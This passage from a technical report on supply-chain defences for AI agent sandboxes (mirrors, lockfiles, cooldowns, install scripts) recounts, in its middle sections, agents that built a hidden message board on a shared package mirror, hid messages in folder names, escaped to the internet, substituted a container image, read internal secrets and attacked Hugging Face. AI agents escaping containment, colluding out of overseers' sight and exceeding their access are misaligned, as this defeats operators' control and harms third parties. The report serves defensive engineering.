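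They also test the block. At startup, each sandbox tries to connect to three addresses where cloud providers supply machine credentials, and the rollout fails if any of them responds. This precaution is sensible because safeguards can fail unnoticed. On an earlier run, the team discovered only after 240 training steps that its software had not been removing the projects' later history. The test covers only those three addresses, so it doesn't show that the package proxy is safe.

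None of these designs would necessarily stop `invented-charts`. If the task allowed PyPI, DSec would let the request through unless its mirror was selective, and Avalon-M1 would let it through unless a rule named the package. Arctic-SWE restricts who can use its package proxy, but that doesn't help unless the proxy also restricts packages. Beam could refuse the request by using a snapshot from before 1 June.

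Zarov and colleagues apply the rule closest to an allowlist, for Rust programs that agents must write from scratch. Before grading a program, their software checks that it uses only its own code and certain packages whose fingerprints they have recorded. It also rejects packages with build scripts. The rule is meant to stop agents from submitting other people's work, but it would also exclude a package published by a stranger.

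### How a mirror became a route to the internet

A mirror is also a program that many agents can reach and attack. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 describes how the agents used a package mirror first to communicate with each other and then as their main way out of the sandbox.

The mirror was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI's sandboxes sent package requests to it instead of to public registries. This was meant to limit outside access and make installation more reliable. But the mirror could connect to the internet, and OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for it.

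The earliest file an agent is known to have left there dates from 20 April. On 8 May an agent received a task that required documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the documents through the mirror, failed, and left a file behind.

On 12 May another agent needed a missing database file and guessed that agents elsewhere might have it. It left a note on the mirror that read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because the shared credential let them write files as well as install packages.

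The notes soon helped agents attack the mirror. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged information about new vulnerabilities. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, exploited another flaw and gained administrator access to the mirror.

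OpenAI had several chances to notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the company missed or failed to act on the first two warnings below.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept their access to the mirror |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected network scanning, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the mirror to communicate and move through the network | The staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
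| 5 July | The mirror had crashed under the agents' traffic, and staff found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover | OpenAI rebuilt the mirror without the shared credential, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |

OpenAI's response in July was much stronger than its earlier ones, but it didn't work. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and told JFrog about the vulnerability. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The rebuilt mirror came online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents had reached the internet through it again. They went on to exploit another previously unknown flaw. They also set up a new message board, this time by putting messages in folder names.

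METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the days that followed. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

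METR also explains that the agents could still exchange messages after the shared credential was removed because the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough to create the folders, and Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) instead attributes this to an upload credential that was "left behind". The two accounts may refer to different message boards, since the May board did depend on the shared credential.

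METR's researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier events or its remedies. Their description of how the agents they studied communicated is still strong evidence, because they had the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

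### What the agents did through the mirror

Once on the internet, the agents found exposed credentials and used them to attack Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for ways to pass ExploitGym, and METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

They also tampered with what the mirror supplied. Beginning on 9 July, one agent got the mirror to store its own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could then have received and run the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Getting an image from an internal mirror under the correct name therefore doesn't guarantee its contents. A machine with a recorded hash of the real image could have detected the substitution.

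On 19 July, another internal model found material for making administrator credentials that the first agents had left in a part of the mirror that anyone could read, and used it to regain control. Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's internal store that day. An alert finally led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and it disclosed their role the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that OpenAI first named Artifactory publicly a week later.

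The intruders in this case were the agents, and no invented package name was involved. But a malicious package has the same access as the agent that installs it, so malware in one of these sandboxes could also have left files on the mirror for other agents or tried to reach the internet by the same route.

OpenAI blocked its research sandboxes from using the mirror, then removed the mirror from that environment. It also disabled 311 collections of files that agents had used for messages, moved the sandboxes into small virtual machines and, at first, cut off all their outside connections. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

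OpenAI's longer-term plan puts separate network controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines. According to SecurityWeek, this should prevent a single compromised workload from opening a path to the internet or to internal networks. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests quickly, but these would address the delay in June only if staff chose to use them.

### A new kind of danger or an ordinary mistake?

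OpenAI concludes that organisations need several overlapping and independent controls, and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Independence matters partly because it makes controls less likely to fail together. If two barriers each fail in 1% of runs, both will fail in 0.01% of runs when their failures are independent, but may both fail in 1% when they rely on the same mirror.

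The events of 9 July show the difference. One agent had broken out of its sandbox into the virtual machine beneath it. When it tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it then got around them through the mirror. The controls had worked as intended, but they allowed access to the mirror, which could itself connect to the internet.

Horatau (2026), who analyses the incident as a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that it was an ordinary failure to separate systems and required no new theory of AI risk. OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared service with a network connection. Designers of web browsers and other sandboxes have long assumed that hostile code will eventually break out, so they limit the damage it can do if it escapes.

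The first part of the story strongly supports Horatau. Agents built the message board in May without exploiting any flaw, and a separate credential and storage area for each agent would have made it much harder to build. Staff also traced the June alert to the mirror and let the test continue. Security teams knew how to avoid these mistakes before language models existed.

Giving each agent its own mirror would not have fully solved the problem, because each mirror would still have needed a way to fetch packages. A single capable agent might have found a flaw in its own mirror, though without help from the others. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, one of them within days of a rebuild, so it makes sense to plan for the failure of a well-separated mirror too.

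OpenAI and Horatau agree on most of the remedy, since both recommend several layers of defence. They differ more over how to describe the cause. OpenAI emphasises what its models could do, while Horatau thinks the environment made some of their behaviour look more impressive than it was.

JFrog concludes that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. Quick repairs help other customers, and JFrog fixed the flaws, but speed would not have been enough here because the agents got past OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July in less than two days. IMDA's *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, recommends combining patching with monitoring and minimal permissions for any package registry that a sandbox can reach.

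A mirror that fetches packages on request needs a connection to the registry while agents are using it. A mirror of approved packages or a snapshot can receive its files beforehand and then run without an internet connection, so an agent that took it over would gain no direct route outside. If agents can only read from it and can't see one another's requests, they also can't easily use it to leave messages. The shared service in Beam and the proxy in Avalon-M1 connect to outside hosts, so their operators have to protect them as likely targets.

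### Prebuilt images with no network

Developers can avoid running a mirror for agents by putting every package the agents need into the sandbox's image and cutting off its network access. `pip install invented-charts` then fails even if an attacker has registered the name. The agent also can't download a recently hijacked package or use a malicious registry named in a project's instructions.

This moves the risk to when the image is built. If the builder, who may be a person or an agent, installs a hostile package, every sandbox that uses the image will contain it. At DeepSeek, agents set up environments interactively, and the system saves the result for use in training and tests. Huang and colleagues describe checks on quality, performance and leaked answers, but these might not reveal that an agent had guessed a package name and installed a stranger's code. A single mistake of this kind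 could reach thousands of rollouts.

If developers build images in advance, they at least have a manageable number to inspect. They can scan each image once, before any rollout uses it, and record exactly what it contains.

One drawback of this approach is the amount of data that must be stored and delivered. Many tasks need their own image, and DeepSeek's system manages petabytes of image data. Huang and colleagues tested a burst of 8,192 containers on ten machines. When each machine had to download whole images before starting, the work took more than an hour and wrote over 1,600 GB to each machine's disks. Fetching only the parts that programs read cut this to about 35 minutes and 700 GB.

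The saving is possible because most of an image goes unused. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, DeepSeek's sampled containers read 4.2% to 13.3% of their image data. Reflection makes a further saving by building many images on the same base and keeping common parts on its machines. In both systems, the machine outside the sandbox can fetch the data, so the agent doesn't need a network connection to get it.

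Images can also be incomplete. Some tests need the internet, including those for the nine tasks that Liu and colleagues dropped, and an agent may need a package that nobody foresaw. A complete image would be very hard to prepare for long scientific tasks such as those in BixBench3, where choosing and installing tools is much of the work, and it would give away part of the answer.

An incomplete image may also encourage agents to attack their environment. The agents that first misused OpenAI's mirror were missing files they needed. OpenAI found that models probed their environment more when the expected tools or internet access were unavailable, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Tasks can be impossible for other reasons too. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

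Developers who cut off the network need to check that each task can be done without it, for example by running a known solution in the offline sandbox. Where agents must choose their own packages, a read-only mirror of approved packages is a reasonable compromise. It takes more preparation than a mirror that fetches packages on request, and it will sometimes lack a package an agent needs. But an agent that requests an invented name gets an error, even if an attacker has registered that name.

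## What do lockfiles, hashes and cooldowns protect against?

Mirrors and allowlists control what a sandbox can download, while a lockfile records exactly which file to install for each dependency of a single project. The lockfile protects the project from unexpected changes to packages it already uses, but not from a bad choice of package.

### One entry in a lockfile

This is a simplified entry from npm's lockfile, `package-lock.json`, for an imaginary package:

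```
"node_modules/example-charts": {
  "version": "2.9.0",
  "resolved": "<address of the package file>",
  "integrity": "sha512-<hash of the package file>",
  "dependencies": { "example-colours": "^1.4.0" }
}
```

The first line gives the folder where npm puts the package. The next lines give the exact version, the file's address and its hash. The last line means that `example-charts` needs `example-colours` in version 1.4.0 or any later 1.x release. The lockfile still pins `example-colours` to one file, because that package has its own entry with a single version and hash.

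When npm installs from this entry, it downloads the file, computes its SHA-512 hash and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash. SHA-512 has 2⁵¹² possible results, so an attacker has no practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The recorded hash usually comes from the registry. When a registry can't supply one, pnpm, a popular alternative to npm, computes it from the downloaded file and stores it for later installations.

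For pip, a line such as `example-charts==2.9.0 --hash=sha256:<hash>` in `requirements.txt` can do the same job. Many projects give only the version, which is weaker because a Python release can contain several files for different systems, and an attacker who took over a project could add a malicious file to an old release. Stephane Robert's blog reports that PyPI now refuses new files for a release after 14 days. A hash would also exclude a malicious file added within those 14 days.

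### Which commands obey the lockfile?

A lockfile protects a project only if the install command follows it.

| Tool | Installs only what the lockfile lists | May change or ignore the lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `npm ci` | `npm install` |
| pnpm | `pnpm ci` | `pnpm add` |
| uv | `uv sync --locked` | `uv sync`, `uv add`, `uv pip install` |
| pip | `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt` | `pip install <name>` |

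According to npm, `npm ci` never writes to the lockfile and can't be used to add individual packages. If the lockfile doesn't match the dependencies in `package.json`, `npm ci` stops with an error, whereas `npm install` updates the lockfile. Kochan's *pnpm 11.0* describes a similar command, `pnpm ci`.

uv, a newer package manager for Python, behaves much like npm. A plain `uv sync` updates an outdated lockfile, and adding `--locked` makes it stop instead. `uv pip install` ignores the lockfile altogether. With `--require-hashes`, pip refuses any package that lacks a recorded hash, including dependencies of dependencies. The file that pip reads here is an ordinary requirements file, but it works as a lockfile if it lists every package with its version and hash.

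### Four attacks on a locked project

Suppose a project locks `example-charts` 2.9.0 on 1 May, and an agent sets up the project on 10 June.

If someone has altered the file since May, its hash no longer matches and the installation stops. PyPI and npm don't let publishers replace a file they have already released, so an altered file is more likely to come from a mirror or a shared cache.

A lockfile protects against most takeovers because it fixes the version that gets installed. If the lockfile records version 2.9.0 and criminals take over the package and publish a hostile 2.9.1, `npm ci` still installs 2.9.0. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an attacker who used a maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests, on 31 March 2026. Projects locked to an earlier version were safe as long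 as nobody updated them.

The lockfile doesn't help if version 2.9.0 was already malicious on 1 May. It then contains the malware's hash, and every later installation fetches the same malware as long as the registry or a mirror still supplies it. A two-hour takeover can have this effect if somebody creates the lockfile during those hours.

A lockfile also doesn't stop the agent from adding a new dependency. `npm install invented-charts` downloads whatever the attacker has published under that name and adds its version and hash to the lockfile. Anyone who later runs `npm ci` on the project gets the attacker's package, and the hash matches.

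An agent that can edit the lockfile can remove its protection against altered files and new versions by changing an entry or deleting the file. Making the file read-only is not enough, because npm has an option, listed in *Config*, to ignore the lockfile during installation. Until a recent change, pnpm skipped the hash check if a lockfile entry had no hash, so someone who could supply an altered file only had to delete the hash to avoid the check. pnpm now rejects such entries.

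Developers can avoid this problem by keeping an approved lockfile outside the sandbox and installing from it in a fresh environment. If the agent has changed its copy, a person can review the changes before anyone else installs from that copy. A mirror that holds only the files listed in the approved lockfile would also block `invented-charts`, whichever command the agent used.

### Old versions keep their old flaws

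A lockfile also keeps a project on versions with known security flaws until somebody updates the lockfile. To estimate how common this is, Bagmar and Saraf searched public GitHub code for projects that specified an exact vulnerable version. They searched for the three most recent vulnerable releases of each package in a small sample and added up the results.

| Ecosystem | Packages searched | Repositories found |
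|---|---|---|
| Python | 20 | About 155,000 |
| npm | 20 | About 519,000 |
| Cargo | 5 | About 11,000 |

These figures are rough. GitHub's search gives approximate totals that include copies of projects, and a repository that uses two of the packages may count twice. But the search left out most packages and all older vulnerable releases. The figures also don't show how many of the projects are still in use, or whether they use the flawed part of the package. The three ecosystems differ in size and in the number of packages searched, so the totals don't reliably show which has the worst problem.

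Agents don't correct old pins on their own. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, every combination of model and harness installed the vulnerable versions. Only Claude Opus 4.8 named the flaws afterwards, in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. A warning after installation is more useful here than with malware, because an ordinary flaw causes no harm until someone exploits it.

The models already had enough information to avoid more vulnerable packages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused one vulnerable package in all ten runs when the instructions told it to check versions for known flaws, compared with two of ten without the instruction. npm prints a warning after installing a vulnerable package. Of the two models tested, Opus passed this warning on to the user in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in one.

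Letting agents choose new versions freely may not solve the problem either. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose versions with known flaws more often than people did (2.46% vs. 1.64%).

Automatic scanners can find old flaws in a lockfile only if they read its format correctly. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* warns that its lockfile can now have two parts, and that a scanner which reads only the first will report no dependencies and no vulnerabilities.

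### Waiting before installing a new version

Projects eventually have to update, and the newest version may be malicious. A cooldown makes the package manager refuse new versions until a set time after publication, in the hope that somebody will find any malware first. Security companies scan new releases, so detection doesn't depend entirely on other users installing the malware.

Santos-Grueiro tested cooldowns on 12 past attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The attacks took place between 2018 and 2026 and included 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The registry's removal date for the remaining release is unknown.

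Releases from the same attack tend to disappear together, so it is safer to count attacks rather than releases. The one-day cooldown kept out every malicious release in 10 of the 12 attacks. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion would be about 55% to 95%. But they came from public reports, which cover only discovered attacks. Malware that stayed hidden for months is probably missing from the sample, and a cooldown would not have stopped it.

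The results are less favourable in a larger collection of 4,229 malicious npm versions, where 76% had a public advisory within a day of publication and 90% within 30 days. The true delays may be shorter, because advisories often appear after npm has removed the malware.

These results apply to a strict cooldown. Since version 11, pnpm has had a loose one-day cooldown by default. If a project accepts any 2.x version of a package and the newest is an hour old, pnpm picks an older one. If no suitable version is old enough, pnpm installs the new one anyway, adds it to a list of exceptions and prints a message.

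The loose rule therefore helps against takeovers of established packages but not against a newly registered invented name. Every version of `invented-charts` is new on its first day, so pnpm has no older version to choose and installs the attacker's package. Setting a waiting period explicitly makes the cooldown strict. pnpm then refuses the package in automated systems and asks for approval in an interactive terminal, where an agent might approve the install.

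pnpm also began checking existing lockfiles against the cooldown in version 11.1.3. This can catch a hostile version that somebody locked a few hours ago, but not one that has passed the waiting period.

Cooldowns can also delay security fixes. If npm's cooldown blocks a fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version and reports an error, and the user has to make an exception. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, has had a three-day cooldown by default since July 2026, but GitHub says it still proposes security updates immediately. Exempting a whole package also removes the protection from its future versions, so exempting one version at a time is safer where the tool allows it.

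### Invented names that attackers registered long ago

Even a strict cooldown protects much less against invented names than against takeovers. An attacker who takes over a popular package has to work fast, because thousands of machines may install the new version within hours and somebody is likely to notice. A package registered under an invented name may attract few users and little attention, so the attacker can wait a week for it to pass a seven-day cooldown.

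A cooldown's protection depends on whether someone detects the malware before the waiting period ends. Suppose a hostile package stays on the registry for 180 days and agents request it at a steady rate. A strict one-day cooldown would block about 0.6% of the requests (1/180), and a seven-day cooldown about 3.9%. If the registry removed the package on its second day, the seven-day cooldown would block every request.

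A cooldown delays an attack in which someone registers a harmless package and adds malware months later. Cooldowns in npm and pnpm go by the age of the version, so an agent would get the older, harmless version until the waiting period ended. An attacker can avoid this delay by including the malware from the start.

### Checking how a version reached the registry

Another kind of check looks for changes in how a project publishes its packages. Many projects publish through an automated workflow, which can leave evidence such as a provenance record. Someone who uploads a malicious version with a stolen password bypasses that workflow, so the version may lack this evidence.

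In November 2025 pnpm introduced an optional rule that blocks a package version if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version. The rule ranks trusted publishing highest, then a provenance record, then no evidence.

Santos-Grueiro measured how often this rule blocks ordinary installations. In September 2026, it blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, or 1.6% (95% confidence interval 0.0% to 4.5%). It blocked 76 of 997 recently updated packages, or 7.6% (4.1% to 11.7%).

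Fourteen of the 16 popular packages failed because of a single harmless release. In 2023 a maintainer of semver, a library for comparing version numbers, manually published a security fix for an older series. The fix lacked the provenance records that newer versions already had, so pnpm treated it as a possible takeover.

The rule can detect an attack only if earlier versions of the package had evidence. This was true of 289 of the 1,654 attacked npm packages in the study, or 17.5%. The interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a single campaign can hit many packages. Two campaigns accounted for about half of the 289, and without them the share falls to 9.3%.

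The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day cooldown would have let through. This suggests that it complements a cooldown, but those five came from two attacks in which Santos-Grueiro had to infer that at least one hostile release lacked evidence. The attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence, since it doesn't check which project the evidence came from.

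Exceptions can also let attackers in. Of 4,516 public repositories that use the rule, 37.1% exempt some packages or versions. The maintainers of axios had published version 0.30.3 without evidence, and the attacker's 0.30.4 also had none. A project that exempted all of axios to install 0.30.3 would also have accepted 0.30.4.

The rule misses attacks like the one on TanStack, in which the project's own workflow published the malicious versions. It also can't flag the first version of an invented package, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

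### Blocking code that runs during installation

Blocking install scripts limits what a malicious package can do if it gets past these checks. According to Socket, almost every worm and credential stealer that has reached npm since late 2025 ran during installation, a route that npm 12 closes by skipping install scripts.

The block also covers some packages without an install script. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm used to automatically build any package that contained a certain settings file, and that it now needs permission to do so.

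npm 12 also refuses packages from Git repositories unless the user allows them. Such a package could include settings that replaced the Git program npm was about to run. As GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) points out, this let a stranger's code run even when the user had disabled install scripts.

Some genuine packages need their install scripts, which gives an agent a reason to approve every script at once.

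More importantly, blocking install scripts does not stop malware that runs when a program imports the package, as WEL1DROPPER did. Pip's `--only-binary :all:` option refuses source archives, which avoids running their build code, but it would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware, whose startup hook ran the next time Python started. Blocking install scripts therefore protects most reliably when a machine downloads packages without running them, for example to inspect them or fill a mirror.

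### Default settings and how agents can change them

The main JavaScript package managers have become stricter, but their defaults in late 2026 still differ. Python's tools offer similar protection mostly through options.

| Package manager | Cooldown | Code that runs during installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | None | Skips unapproved install scripts |
| pnpm 11 and 12 | One day, loose | Stops if a dependency has an unapproved build script |
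| pip | Available through `--uploaded-prior-to` | Builds source archives unless told not to |
| uv | Available through `exclude-newer` | Builds source archives unless told not to |

These settings can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Before version 12, pnpm ignored settings it didn't recognise, so a misspelled cooldown setting gave no protection. A commenter on Hacker News complains that when someone requests a version that is too new, uv responds as though that version didn't exist. An agent could conclude that it had the wrong package and try another name.

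An agent can also turn off an npm cooldown in the same command that installs a package, because npm gives command-line options priority over settings in project and user files. To prevent this, a developer can apply the cooldown on a mirror outside the sandbox and block direct access to the public registry.
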